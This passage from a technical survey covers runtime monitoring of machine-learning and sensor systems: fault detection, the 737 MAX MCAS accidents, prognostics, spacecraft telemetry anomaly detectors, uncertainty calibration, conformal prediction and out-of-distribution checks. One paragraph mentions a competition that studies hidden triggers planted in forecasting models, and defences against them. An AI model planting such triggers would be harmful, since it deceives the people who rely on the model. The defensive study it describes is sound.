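Isolating a fault gets harder once the filter has used bad measurements. The faulty camera's measurements pull the prediction towards them, so the healthy receiver's residual grows too. Designers can run several filters that each leave out one sensor, or choose the filter's gains so that a fault shows mainly in the faulty sensor's residual. *Distributed Algorithms for Filtering, Estimation, and Fault Detection over Cyber-Physical-Systems* (2026) describes gains that shrink a fault's effect on other sensors' residuals by a chosen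 factor. After isolating the fault, a spacecraft can exclude the faulty sensor or estimate and subtract its bias, as in *Fault-Tolerant Spacecraft Attitude Determination using State Estimation Techniques* (2025).

At ten measurements a second, a false-alarm rate of 1% produces six false alarms a minute. The multi-robot design therefore declares a fault only after several consecutive failed tests. If successive errors were independent, three failures in a row would occur by chance about once in 28 hours. Errors in successive camera images are seldom independent, so the true rate would be higher. The design also stops declaring new faults when the prediction becomes very uncertain, because a large $S$ lets almost any measurement pass.

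Averaging helps detect small, persistent faults. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) recommends a moving average of $d$ for each sensor to expose slow degradation. A bias of one standard deviation in both dimensions rarely pushes a single two-dimensional reading past 9.21, but it raises the average of $d$ from 2 to 4, which is above the 1% threshold of 3.18 for an average of 20 independent readings. Averaging can still miss a drift that is slow enough for the filter to follow, because the residual stays small while the error in the estimate grows.

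### The Boeing 737 MAX

The Boeing 737 MAX had two angle-of-attack sensors, one on each side of the nose. A flight-control function called MCAS moved the horizontal tail to push the nose down when the angle of attack was too high, but it used only one of the sensors on any flight. On 29 October 2018, that sensor read about 21° too high on Lion Air flight 610, and MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down. *Accredited representative to NTSC investigation of collision with terrain*, a summary by the Australian Transport Safety Bureau, records that all 189 people on board died about 13 minutes after take-off.

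According to the *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019) by Indonesia's transport safety committee, KNKT, a workshop had miscalibrated the sensor during an earlier repair. The flight recorder logged the disagreement between the two sensors from the take-off roll onwards, so the information needed to detect the fault was on board, but nothing in the cockpit showed it. Boeing had intended a warning message for such disagreements, but the software displayed it only on aircraft with an optional angle-of-attack indicator, which Lion Air had chosen not to enable.

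The fault had also occurred on the aircraft's previous flight. That crew switched off the electric trim, which stopped MCAS, and landed safely in Jakarta. They logged the disagreements in airspeed and altitude but not the stall warning or the runaway trim, and the engineer cleaned the air-pressure lines instead of checking the vane. KNKT concluded that the missing message had contributed to the failure to find the fault, because the repair procedure for that message included comparing the two angles.

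Boeing had classified an unwanted MCAS activation as "major", a category that did not require a fault tree analysis or a second sensor. Its simulator tests moved the tail by up to 0.6°, although the final design allowed 2.5°, and did not cover repeated activations. Boeing's records showed 25 stall-warning activations, mostly caused by angle-of-attack failures, in more than 240 million flight hours. Boeing knew this rare fault could happen but underestimated its consequences. KNKT lists nine contributing factors, including pilot training and the incomplete log entry, so the missing comparison alone does not explain the accident. Less than five months later, a faulty angle-of-attack signal also triggered MCAS on an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX. All 157 people on board died, according to SKYbrary's *B38M, en-route south east of Addis Ababa Ethiopia, 2019*, an entry in an online library of aviation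 safety.

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) directive *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2020) requires software that compares the two sensors and disables MCAS for the rest of the flight if their readings differ by more than 5.5° for a specified time. MCAS may also activate only once for each high-angle event. Several commenters, including the British pilots' union, asked for a third source that could outvote a faulty sensor. The FAA replied that detecting a disagreement is enough because the aircraft can fly and land safely without MCAS. A function that has to keep working after a fault would need the third source.

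The FAA also distinguished failures that damage a sensor's electrical circuit, which the computer detects by itself, from failures that leave the circuit intact. In both accidents the circuit worked and the computer accepted the angle as valid, so even a thorough electrical self-test on the vane would have missed the error.

### Dirty and blocked lenses

Cameras and lidars (which measure distance by timing reflected laser pulses) sit behind glass that collects mud, ice and insects. As a vehicle moves, the scene shifts across the camera's image but a splash of mud stays in place. Software can measure how much each patch of the image changes over a few seconds, or how much fine detail it contains, and flag patches where either is low. This check can wrongly flag clear sky, or any scene when the car is waiting at a traffic light. On a landing approach, the point on the runway that the aircraft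 is flying towards also stays almost still in the image. Some designs instead use a small neural network trained to label patches as clean, smeared or opaque. This works on a single image but needs training examples of each kind of dirt.

Dirt on a lidar's window reflects part of each pulse back almost at once and weakens the rest. Very early echoes combined with faint or missing returns from one sector therefore suggest a blockage. Missing returns alone are weaker evidence, because open sky reflects nothing back and dark surfaces absorb the light. In a rotating lidar, an ageing laser shortens the range in every direction, whereas mud on a fixed window affects only the directions it covers.

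Comparing sensors helps here too. In an example in *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, a camera in a storm intermittently fails the chi-squared test while the radar keeps passing. The filter can then increase the camera's assumed noise, so its measurements count for less, and restore the old value when the rain stops. Many perception networks combine camera and lidar data in a way that tolerates a degraded input. Possenti, Cianca and colleagues (2026), in *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles*, point out that this masks the fault without identifying the sensor responsible. The car may then drive on with less redundancy than its designers assumed.

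Most public recordings of difficult conditions concentrate on weather and contain few examples of failing hardware, lost calibration or combinations of faults. Possenti and colleagues released software for testing that adds faults to recorded data. It offers 41 types of fault for cameras, 27 for lidars and 26 for radars, each at four levels of severity, and labels every affected frame. The added faults imitate symptoms, so a system that performs well on artificial mud may not perform well on real mud.

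A dirty lens is hard to classify because it is both a sensor problem and an unfamiliar image. Possenti and colleagues assign dead pixels and lost calibration to ISO 26262, but dirt on the window to the SOTIF standard, ISO 21448. Hodge and colleagues count blurred camera images as a covariate shift, which also makes them a matter for out-of-distribution detection. The classification affects who has to deal with the problem. A hardware team can leave mud out of its calculations in good faith, because mud depends on the road and the season and so has no failure rate in FIT.

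A dedicated blockage check identifies a cause, so the car can respond by washing the lens. A general detector of unfamiliar images may react to the same smear, but it may also react to snow beside the runway, and washing the lens won't help with that. Designers who use both shouldn't count two alarms as independent evidence, because one smear can trigger both. Neither alarm proves that the network is wrong, since it may still place the runway box correctly when there is mud in a corner of the image. How the car should respond is a separate problem, and is one of the issues in a US investigation of Tesla's driver-assistance system in poor visibility.

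### Vibration and remaining useful life

Gears and bearings usually show signs of wear before they break. Helicopters carry accelerometers on their gearboxes to measure vibration, because many parts between the engine and rotor have no backup. If a shaft turns 50 times a second and its gear has 30 teeth, the teeth mesh 1,500 times a second, and a healthy gear vibrates mainly at that frequency and its multiples. A cracked tooth adds a small jolt once per turn.

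To find the jolt, software cuts the recording into single turns of the shaft and averages them. Over 100 turns, random vibration shrinks to a tenth of its size, while anything that repeats with the shaft remains. The software then removes the regular meshing and computes the kurtosis of what is left,

$$K = \frac{\frac{1}{N}\sum_i (x_i-\bar{x})^4}{\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_i (x_i-\bar{x})^2\right)^2}.$$

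Gaussian noise has a kurtosis of 3, and isolated spikes raise it. Each gear and bearing has its own frequencies, so the result also helps to locate the damaged part.

Some cracks produce too little vibration for monitoring systems to detect. In April 2016 a gear broke in the main gearbox of an Airbus H225 helicopter near Turøy in Norway, the rotor detached, and all 13 people on board died. Norwegian investigators found that a fatigue crack had grown largely beneath the gear's surface without any warning from the monitoring systems. The gear was one of several that circle inside the gearbox, so its vibration reached the fixed sensors by a constantly changing path.

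Prognostics extrapolates measured wear to predict when a part will fail. If a wear indicator reads $w$, the part fails at $L$, and wear grows at a rate $g$, the remaining useful life is $(L-w)/g$. With $w=6$, $L=10$ and $g=0.02$ per hour, the estimate is 200 hours. If $g$ has a standard deviation of 0.005 per hour, the 90% interval runs from about 142 to 340 hours. It is lopsided because dividing by a small rate gives a very long life. Waiting the full 200 hours would be too late about half the time, so a cautious operator replaces the part before 142 hours.

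Wear rarely increases at a constant rate. A particle filter handles this by simulating thousands of possible combinations of current wear and growth rate and discarding those that fit the measurements poorly. It then runs the rest forward until each reaches the failure level. The spread of their failure times is the uncertainty of the estimate. This spread covers only what the simulation includes, so it can miss changes such as harder flying next month. Records of parts that ran to failure are also scarce, because good maintenance replaces parts before they fail. When the method works, it gives hours or weeks of notice, whereas a neural network can go from a correct answer to a wrong one between two images.

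### Spacecraft and learned fault detectors

A spacecraft far from Earth may have to diagnose itself. NASA tested self-diagnosis on the Deep Space 1 probe in May 1999 with a program called Livingstone, part of the Remote Agent experiment. Engineers had specified each component's possible modes (a valve may be open, closed, or stuck in either position) and how each mode would affect the sensor readings. When the readings contradicted the expected modes, Livingstone searched for the most probable combination of modes that would explain them. For example, one stuck valve is usually a more likely explanation than two sensors failing at once.

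NASA simulated three failures. Remote Agent reactivated an electronics unit that had stopped working, ignored a sensor that gave false readings, and switched to a control mode that did not need a thruster stuck in the off position. A real fault also interrupted the experiment. A timing error in Remote Agent's own software blocked a command to shut down the ion engine, and people on the ground noticed that the engine was still running. Livingstone's models covered the spacecraft's equipment but not the program that contained the error.

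More recently, researchers have trained detectors on telemetry, the measurements that a spacecraft sends to the ground. Many operators still use alarms that trigger when a value leaves a fixed range, according to *Toward Deployable Satellite Anomaly Detection* (2026). These alarms miss values that are within the range but abnormal under the current conditions, such as a solar panel temperature that stays high in the Earth's shadow.

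The European Space Agency has published annotated telemetry from real missions as a benchmark. Spacecraft operators and machine learning engineers worked on it together for over a year, according to *Trojan Horse Hunt in Time Series Forecasting for Space Operations* (2025). The benchmark covers 84 months of one mission and 21 months of another. *Deep Learning-Based Anomaly Detection in Spacecraft Telemetry on Edge Devices* (2026) reports that only 148 of the benchmark's 844 annotated events are anomalies. Most of the unusual behaviour that experts annotated was therefore not a fault, and a detector that flagged every annotated event and nothing else would be right about 18% of the time.

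*A Hierarchical Ensemble Pipeline for Anomaly Detection in ESA Satellite Telemetry* (2026) describes an anomaly detector designed for a competition on this data, in which 58 of 76 channels needed monitoring. The detector extracts statistical features and short, characteristic waveforms from the measurements, then combines several levels of models.

*Structure-Aware Unsupervised Anomaly Detection for Spacecraft Telemetry with Adaptive EVT Thresholding* (2026) describes a method that needs no labelled faults. It chooses a detection technique based on each mission's statistics, because the missions differ so much that one technique may not suit them all. It can start in the second month of operation and retrains every month. Its developers report that it matches or beats industrial baselines trained on labelled data.

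That method sets its thresholds with extreme value theory, which estimates how often scores higher than almost any yet seen should occur. In the standard procedure, engineers choose a fairly high starting level $t$, fit a curve with scale $\sigma$ and shape $\gamma$ to the $N_t$ scores out of $n$ that exceed it, and calculate the level that a score should pass with probability $q$:

$$z_q = t + \frac{\sigma}{\gamma}\left[\left(\frac{qn}{N_t}\right)^{-\gamma} - 1\right].$$

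If 200 of 10,000 scores exceed 3, with $\sigma = 1$ and $\gamma = 0.1$, the threshold for a false-alarm probability of one in 10,000 is about 10. This assumes that future healthy scores will resemble past ones.

Learned detectors can also identify which sensor has failed. *Data-Driven Sensor Fault Diagnosis with Proven Guarantees* (2025) trains a separate recurrent network for each of four sensors to track faults in that sensor but not in the others. Over 1,000 test data sets, each network's mean error stayed between 0.0041 and 0.0089, whether the first sensor, the second or both had failed.

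A detector learned from telemetry can itself be wrong without any sign of trouble. If it is retrained monthly, it may learn a battery's slow decline as normal, because each month's data come from a slightly weaker battery. An attacker could also tamper with the model. The *Trojan Horse Hunt* competition uses three channels of the European telemetry to study hidden triggers planted in forecasting models. Engineers can keep a few fixed limits that retraining cannot change, and they can test each new version on stored telemetry from early in the mission, with known faults added, before it replaces the old one.

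## Letting the model estimate its own uncertainty

Checks on the computer, the sensors and the machinery don't use any information from inside the network, which researchers in uncertainty estimation think is a waste. A network classifying a grey strip as a runway or a road may give "runway" a share of 0.51 or 0.99. The rest of the aircraft receives the same answer in both cases, and only these numbers distinguish a near tie from a clear decision.

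They also argue that a graded probability is more useful than an alarm, because a planner usually has more than two options. Suppose a car may have an obstacle ahead with probability $p$. With invented penalties, the average penalty is $100p$ for driving on, $1+20p$ for slowing down (a slower car does less harm), and 5 for braking hard, whether or not anything is there. Driving on has the lowest average penalty when $p$ is below 0.0125, braking hard when it is above 0.2, and slowing down in between. A yes-or-no alarm cannot produce all three responses. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a self-driving car that relies more on its other sensors for braking when its detection network reports low confidence. If the network reports a variance with each position, a Kalman filter can use that variance directly as the sensor noise for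 that image.

This works only if the probability is accurate. If the network reports a 0.5% chance of an obstacle in situations where one is present 5% of the time, the car keeps driving at an average cost of 5, although slowing down would have cost 2.

### Softmax confidence and temperature scaling

The estimate that needs the least computation is the maximum softmax probability, $\hat{p} = \max_k p_k$, the largest of the class probabilities that a classifier already computes. It is often too high. Class scores of 2, 1 and 0 give the top class a probability of 67%, and tripling them to 6, 3 and 0 raises it to 95%. In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) attribute much of the problem to the softmax's exponential function, which turns small increases in the scores into large changes in the probabilities. When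 they fed random noise into a network that reads handwritten digits, its average confidence was 91%.

Training also drives the scores apart. The usual loss for one image is $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the share of the correct class. Once the network classifies almost every training image correctly, it can still lower the loss by becoming more confident. Raising $p$ from 90% to 99% reduces the loss from 0.105 to 0.010. The network remains highly confident on new images, even though some of its answers are wrong. Guo and colleagues observed this in a 110-layer image classifier. Late in training, its error rate on test images fell from 29% to 27% while its loss on them got worse. Deeper and wider networks were more overconfident, although Guo and colleagues do not claim to have shown the cause.

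They measure the problem with the expected calibration error (ECE). It sorts $n$ predictions into bins $B_m$ by confidence and averages the gap between each bin's accuracy and its mean confidence:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_m \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|.$$

Suppose a network makes 100 predictions with 90% confidence, of which 70 are right, and 100 with 60% confidence, of which 60 are right. The gaps are 20 and 0 percentage points, so the ECE is 10%. The 110-layer network's ECE was 16.53% on a dataset with 100 classes.

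Temperature scaling corrects this by dividing every score by a single number $T$ before the softmax:

$$\hat{q} = \max_k \frac{e^{z_k/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}.$$

Dividing the scores 6, 3 and 0 by a temperature of 3 turns them back into 2, 1 and 0, and lowers the confidence from 95% to 67%. Engineers choose the $T$ that minimizes the loss on labelled images held out from training, which takes a fraction of a second. In the same test, this correction cut the ECE from 16.53% to 1.26%. A more flexible correction with a full matrix of parameters overfitted the held-out images and raised the ECE to 25.49%.

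Dividing the scores by the temperature $T$ never changes which class scores highest, so accuracy stays the same. With two classes, the images also keep their order from least to most confident, so every threshold on the old confidence has an equivalent on the new one that rejects exactly the same images. With more classes, the order can change somewhat. Temperature scaling therefore helps a planner that uses the confidence as a probability much more than an alarm that only compares it with a threshold.

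### Dropout sampling and ensembles

A softmax output comes from one set of trained weights. Other weights might fit the training data equally well but give a different answer for a new image. This is epistemic uncertainty, and a single output cannot show it. Bayesian methods treat the weights as random and average the predictions over their distribution. Ferreira and colleagues consider provably accurate versions of these methods too slow for real-time use, so engineers approximate the average with a few samples.

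Dropout is a training technique that sets randomly chosen units of the network to zero at each step, so that the network doesn't depend too much on any of them. Engineers normally switch it off after training, but Monte Carlo dropout leaves it on. The computer processes the same image perhaps 20 times, each time with different units at zero, then uses the average of the outputs as the prediction and their spread as the uncertainty. *Reliable uncertainty quantification for 2D/3D anatomical landmark localization using multi-output conformal prediction* (2025) credits the idea to Gal and Ghahramani, who showed in 2016 that it approximates averaging predictions over possible values of the network's weights.

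The method needs only one set of weights, and engineers can apply it to a network someone else has trained. But according to *Resource-Efficient and Robust Inference of Deep and Bayesian Neural Networks* (2025), the method often underestimates epistemic uncertainty, and its results depend on the dropout rate. In medical image experiments, *Rethinking Uncertainty in Segmentation* (2026) found little benefit beyond 20 to 30 passes. Dropout also marked large regions as somewhat uncertain instead of locating the errors.

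*Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (2016) proposed estimating uncertainty with a deep ensemble, a group of networks with the same design. Engineers train each network separately from different random starting weights and average the outputs. The networks should agree where the training data determine the answer, but they can disagree elsewhere. Ensemble members differ more from one another than dropout samples do, because dropout samples all come from the same trained weights. *VOLTA* (2026) cites earlier comparisons in which ensembles clearly beat dropout on out-of-distribution images and were best at separating aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty.

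### Splitting the uncertainty in two

The separation uses entropy, which measures how spread out a set of probabilities is:

$$H(p) = -\sum_k p_k \log_2 p_k.$$

It is 0 bits for a certain answer and 1 bit for even odds between two classes. For $M$ networks with outputs $p_1, \dots, p_M$ and average $\bar{p}$,

$$\underbrace{H(\bar{p})}_{\text{total}} = \underbrace{\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m} H(p_m)}_{\text{aleatoric}} + \underbrace{H(\bar{p}) - \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m} H(p_m)}_{\text{epistemic}}.$$

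The aleatoric part is the average uncertainty of the individual members. The epistemic part, also called mutual information, is the extra uncertainty from their disagreement. It is never negative, because the averaged distribution is at least as uncertain as the members are on average.

The following table compares two invented ensembles of four networks each. The number for each member is its estimated probability that the strip in the image is a runway rather than a road.

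| Ensemble | Members | Average | Total | Aleatoric | Epistemic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsure | 0.50, 0.50, 0.50, 0.50 | 0.50 | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| In disagreement | 0.95, 0.95, 0.05, 0.05 | 0.50 | 1 bit | 0.29 bits | 0.71 bits |

The average is the same in both rows, so a monitor that used only the average could not distinguish them. A closer view may be enough when the members are all unsure. When the members disagree, each gives a clear answer, but the training data did not determine which one is right. A closer view may not help then, so the pilot has a better reason to take over, and engineers have a reason to label such images and retrain.

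The labels on the two parts are approximate. Four networks may all output 0.50 because none of them learned a feature that would have settled the classification, and the formula would then count a gap in learning as noise in the data. It is more dangerous if all four output 0.95 for a strip that is really a road, because the total is then only 0.29 bits and the epistemic part is zero.

When the output is a number, such as a position or a distance, uncertainty is measured with variances instead of entropies. If member $m$ predicts a mean $\mu_m$ and a variance $\sigma_m^2$, the total variance is the average of the $\sigma_m^2$ (the aleatoric part) plus the variance of the $\mu_m$ (the epistemic part). Suppose three networks predict that the left edge of the runway is at pixels 312, 314 and 316, each with a standard deviation of 1 pixel. The aleatoric variance is 1, the epistemic variance is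 2.7, and the combined standard deviation is 1.9 pixels, almost twice that of any single network.

### Estimates from a single pass

To predict a variance, a network needs one extra output and a different loss. For a true value $y$, engineers commonly train it with

$$L = \frac{(y-\mu)^2}{2\sigma^2} + \frac{1}{2}\ln \sigma^2.$$

A larger variance reduces the first term, which penalizes wrong predictions, but increases the second, so the loss is lowest when $\sigma^2$ matches the typical squared error on similar images. The network can thus learn, for example, that its errors grow with distance. It learns mainly aleatoric uncertainty, because the loss only measures errors on training images.

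Evidential networks add an output for epistemic uncertainty and train it with a modified loss. Other designs train one network to reproduce the spread of an ensemble's predictions, or pack several small networks into one. Sudhakar, Karaman and Sze (2026) note in *UfM* that such methods are fast but generally less robust than ensembles when the input distribution shifts.

One method uses the camera's movement. The same chair may appear in many frames, and a network that estimates depth from images should place it in the same spot each time. The software summarizes earlier predictions as a few hundred three-dimensional blobs (Gaussians), matches them with blobs from the new frame, and adds the distance between matched blobs to the uncertainty. The network runs once per image, but the method requires a known camera position and a scene in which nothing else moves. If the network misplaces the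 chair in the same way in every frame, the matched blobs will still be close together, and the error will add little to the uncertainty.

### Split conformal prediction

None of these estimates comes with a guarantee, but conformal prediction can add one to any of them. Its split version is simple enough to derive here.

Engineers hold out $n$ labelled images from training. They give each image a score $s_i$ that is high when the model gives little support to the correct class, such as one minus the softmax output for that class. They then sort the scores from smallest to largest, $s_{(1)} \le \dots \le s_{(n)}$. When a new image arrives, its correct label is unknown, so its score $s_{n+1}$ is unknown too.

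The procedure assumes that the $n+1$ images are exchangeable, meaning that every order in which they could have arrived is equally likely. Without ties, the new score is then equally likely to hold any rank from smallest to largest among all $n+1$. It is one of the $k$ smallest with probability $k/(n+1)$, and this happens exactly when it does not exceed the $k$-th smallest calibration score:

$$P\bigl(s_{n+1} \le s_{(k)}\bigr) = \frac{k}{n+1}.$$

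To keep the error rate at or below a target $\alpha$, this probability must be at least $1-\alpha$. The smallest rank that achieves this is

$$k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil.$$

With 99 calibration scores and a 10% error target, $k = 100 \times 0.9 = 90$, so the threshold $q$ is the 90th smallest score. For each new image, the system keeps every class whose score would be at most $q$:

$$C(x) = \{\,y : 1 - p_y(x) \le q\,\}.$$

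The set $C(x)$ contains the correct class with at least 90% probability. If $q$ is 0.7, the system keeps every class with a share of at least 0.3. An image with shares of 0.65 for runway, 0.33 for road and 0.02 for river gets the set {runway, road}, and one with 0.97 for runway gets {runway} alone. A designer could let the aircraft continue automatically only when the set has one member. For the position of a runway edge, the score can be the error's size. If the 90th smallest error is 3 pixels, the system reports its prediction plus or minus 3 pixels.

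The guarantee holds however bad the model is, because a poor model gets larger sets. It also holds for small $n$, but the lowest possible error target with 99 images is 1%, and a target of 0.1% needs at least 999 images.

However, the 90% is an average over new images and over possible calibration sets. With one particular set of 99 images, the true figure typically lies within about 3 percentage points of 90%. The guarantee also does not cover the one-class sets separately. Suppose 80 of 100 images get one class, which is wrong for 10 of them, and the other 20 get two classes that always include the correct one. The sets contain the correct class 90% of the time, but an aircraft that acts only on one-class sets is wrong one time in eight.

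Exchangeability can easily fail in deployment. Sudhakar and colleagues did not use conformal prediction for their robot because they had no calibration data from its deployment and did not consider its data exchangeable.

### What the estimates cost on board

Sudhakar and colleagues also measured the time and memory that several methods need on a Jetson AGX Orin, a computer that Nvidia sells for robots and vehicles. Their depth network takes 27 milliseconds per image and uses 138 MB of memory without an uncertainty estimate. The table shows how much each method adds to these figures. The last column is a calibration error for the claim that the depth is right to within 25%, averaged over 100 indoor video sequences from a different dataset than the training data. BatchEnsemble is an ensemble whose members share most of their weights.

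| Method | Passes | Added memory | Added time | Added energy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of 10 | 10 | 1,245 MB | 252 ms | 1,857 mJ | 17% |
| BatchEnsemble of 10 | 10 | 2 MB | not reported | 1,580 mJ | 22% |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 10 | 0.01 MB | not reported | 1,854 mJ | 24% |
| Evidential network | 1 | 0.03 MB | not reported | 30 mJ | 22% |
| Variance output | 1 | 0.01 MB | 2 ms | 10 mJ | 24% |
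| Variance output and motion | 1 | 0.24 MB | 25 ms | 61 mJ | 13% |

Processing an image takes 279 milliseconds with the ensemble, instead of 27. An aircraft flying at 70 metres per second would travel almost 20 metres in that time, compared with 2. Running the members on separate processors would shorten the delay but not save energy. Dropout avoids the extra memory but uses just as much energy. With a smaller depth network that takes 12 milliseconds, an ensemble of ten still adds 112 milliseconds, although fewer members may be enough. An ensemble may not fit in memory on the smallest computers. *TCUQ* (2025), which compares methods on microcontrollers, uses ensembles of five and marks those that don't fit as "out of memory".

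The motion-based method had the lowest calibration error of the six and used about 3% of the ensemble's energy. It also processed 30 images per second on a miniature car with a Raspberry Pi computer. The comparison covers one task in static rooms, where the method's assumptions hold, so the result may not apply to a busy street. Temperature scaling and conformal thresholds add almost no computation during operation, since they need only a division or a comparison for each class.

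### Confidence when conditions change

The best-known early comparison is *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* by Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019). They trained image classifiers on clean photographs and tested them on 16 kinds of distortion at five levels of intensity. Temperature scaling gave a low calibration error on clean and slightly distorted images, but the error rose sharply as the distortion increased, because the temperature had been set using held-out clean photographs and stayed the same.

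Ensembles stayed best calibrated under strong distortion, and five members were enough to get most of the benefit. The benefit did not come from size alone, since a single network with twice as many filters did no better than an ordinary one. On images of a completely different kind, such as letters shown to a digit classifier, most methods gave wrong answers with high confidence.

Studies from 2026 confirm the problem with temperature scaling but not always the advantage of ensembles. Beemelmanns, Nekrasov and colleagues (2026), in *Query2Uncertainty*, tested two detectors that draw three-dimensional boxes around cars, pedestrians and other objects in recorded city traffic. They calibrated the detectors on clean recordings and then applied ten kinds of corruption at three levels. For the camera-based detector, the average gap between confidence and the share of correct boxes was:

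| Correction | Clean recordings | Corrupted recordings |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.6% | 13.0% |
| One temperature for all classes | 7.9% | 12.3% |
| Separate curve for each class | 3.0% | 7.4% |
| Separate curve for each class, with density | 3.0% | 7.2% |

Isotonic regression produces the separate curves by fitting a step function that never decreases, mapping the model's confidence to observed precision. Most of the improvement came from treating each class separately, since the recordings contain far more of some classes than of others. The gap between confidence and precision still more than doubled when the inputs were corrupted.

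The last row also uses a density estimate, which measures how closely the network's internal description of an object resembles its descriptions of correctly detected training objects. The density estimate helped only slightly with corrupted images. It helped more when Beemelmanns and colleagues trained and calibrated a camera detector in Boston and tested it in Singapore, reducing the gap from 5.1% to 3.6%. It took 0.6 or 9 milliseconds on a data-centre processor, depending on the estimator, and would probably take longer on an on-board computer.

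Ensembles and dropout did poorly on the clean recordings. An ensemble of six detectors had a gap of 9.1%, worse than the uncorrected single detector, and it was also less accurate. Averaging class probabilities is easy, but each detector produces its own list of boxes, and software has to decide which boxes belong to the same object. In crowded scenes, the software merged neighbouring traffic cones and barriers. The poor result may be due more to this merging step than to ensembles themselves, but anyone who uses an ensemble for detection has to solve the same problem. Calibration of this kind also covers only the boxes that a detector draws, so a pedestrian it misses completely has no confidence score.

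Sudhakar and colleagues found that the disagreement between an ensemble's predictions can be small even when their errors are large. Their ensembles, trained on indoor scenes, had close to zero accuracy on forests, streets and city driving, yet the estimated uncertainty stayed far too low, with or without the motion-based method. If all the predictions lie within about a metre of one another while the true distance is tens of metres greater, their spread cannot reveal an error of that size.

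### The objection that models can be confidently wrong

A network's confidence comes from the same training as its answers. Schotschneider and colleagues consider monitors based on the network's output simple to use but limited, because networks tend to give confident wrong answers in unfamiliar scenes.

Defenders reply that a monitor can use inaccurate confidence scores as long as they are lower for wrong answers than for right ones. Hendrycks and Gimpel tested this on a classifier that sorted objects into ten kinds with a 5% error rate. Its confidence averaged 80% when it was wrong, so it was a poor estimate of the chance of being right. But a randomly chosen right answer had higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one 93% of the time. Even the digit network, with its 91% confidence on noise, was more confident on real digits than on noise in 90% of comparisons.

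The reply is correct but incomplete, because 93% still leaves many false alarms when errors are rare. Averaged over all detection rates, only 43% of the object classifier's rejected answers were wrong. Random rejection would have given 5%, so the signal does help identify errors, but a car that acted on it would mostly be reacting to correct answers. Ferreira and colleagues add that softmax-based scores seem to be worse at detecting a model's errors than at detecting new classes or degraded images.

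Defenders can also answer that softmax confidence is only the crudest estimate. Ensembles and comparisons across views catch some errors that a single output misses. In the indoor tests, the motion-based method improved on the ensemble mainly by raising the uncertainty where the ensemble was confident and wrong, but it also assigned too much uncertainty to some correct predictions. Ferreira and colleagues accept that a clear understanding of model uncertainty would in theory be enough for a safety monitor, but they argue that the available approximations are either too slow or not reliable enough for safety-critical systems. The measurements on embedded hardware support the objection about speed in the case of ensembles. The faster methods look usable near the conditions in which engineers calibrated them, but the outdoor tests show that they can fail badly elsewhere. A model's uncertainty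 also differs from the unfamiliarity of its input, which is why Beemelmanns and colleagues had to add a separate density estimate to account for the training data.

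## Detecting inputs unlike the training data

Testing measures how often a network is right on the kinds of input in the test set. Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues (2024), in *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II*, a joint report by the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) and the Swiss company Daedalean, express the resulting guarantee as a bound on the average error. With $\Omega(x)$ for the correct answer, $f$ for the model and $m$ for a measure of error, it is

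$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{X}}\bigl[m(\Omega(x), f(x))\bigr] < E_{\text{dev}} + \varepsilon.$$

$E_{\text{dev}}$ is the average error during development, and $\varepsilon$ is a margin that shrinks as the data grows. The bound holds only if the inputs in operation come from the same distribution $\mathcal{X}$ as the development data. If engineers test a network on 10,000 clear-weather approaches and the aircraft then flies into snow, the error rate could be 2% or 60%, and they can't tell which from the test results.

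Researchers who study out-of-distribution (OOD) detection conclude that a machine should detect when it has left the conditions its tests covered, and that they don't need to know how the network will fail there. Examples of failures are slow and sometimes dangerous to collect, but the training data already exist, and a monitor built from them can react to conditions that nobody thought of. However, the monitor also rejects unfamiliar inputs that the network would have handled correctly.

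### Checking operating conditions with rules

The simplest check compares instrument readings with limits that engineers set in advance. Torens, Jünger and colleagues (2025), in *Runtime monitoring of operational design domain to safeguard machine learning components*, built one for a drone that stood in for an air taxi. A network searches images from the drone's downward-facing camera for people on the landing site. The network's limits are narrower than the aircraft's:

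| Condition | Aircraft | Network |
|---|---|---|
| Altitude | 0 to 100 m | 20 to 50 m |
| Speed | 0 to 15 m/s | 0 to 10 m/s |
| Camera angle | −45° to +45° | −10° to +10° |

Each limit controls how the image looks. People look smaller from higher up, speed blurs the image, and a tilted camera shows people from an unusual angle. The monitor also checks that the drone stays over the airfield, where the background is uniform. Beyond it, trees, cars and houses would appear in the image.

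In twelve test flights, eleven of them over mannequins, Torens and colleagues deliberately broke some of these limits, flying at up to 80 metres or with the camera tilted by 45°. On 587 labelled images from all the flights, 74% of the network's boxes were correct and it found 51% of the mannequins. On the images within the limits, 96% of the boxes were correct and the network found 87% of the mannequins, still missing about one in eight. The size of the improvement depends on how many flights broke the limits and by how much.

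Dario and colleagues point out that engineers can verify and certify such rules much more easily than a learned monitor. But a rule needs a sensor for the condition it checks. Software can calculate the sun's height from the time and the aircraft's position, and an airport's weather report gives the visibility, but neither reveals a patch of fog over one end of the runway. Even altitude requires a calculation, because a satellite receiver measures height above a mathematical model of the Earth's shape. The drone's software has to subtract the height of the terrain, which it gets from a map.

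Separate limits can also be too crude. EASA's definition of an ODD allows the range of one parameter to depend on another. For example, a drone flying at 10 metres per second moves 5 centimetres during a 5-millisecond exposure. If a pixel covers 1 centimetre of ground at an altitude of 20 metres, the image smears over five pixels. At 50 metres, the pixel covers 2.5 centimetres and the image smears over only two, so the drone could fly faster without more blur. *Runtime Monitors for Operational Design Domains of Black-Box ML-Models* proposes learning the limits instead. Its monitor uses a sequence of observations to predict whether the system is about to leave its ODD.

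### Checking simple properties of the image

Torens and colleagues' second monitor uses the image itself, which it reduces to four numbers between 0 and 1. Brightness is the average grey value, and saturation is the average strength of the colours. Entropy measures how varied the grey values are. If $p_i$ is the share of pixels with grey value $i$,

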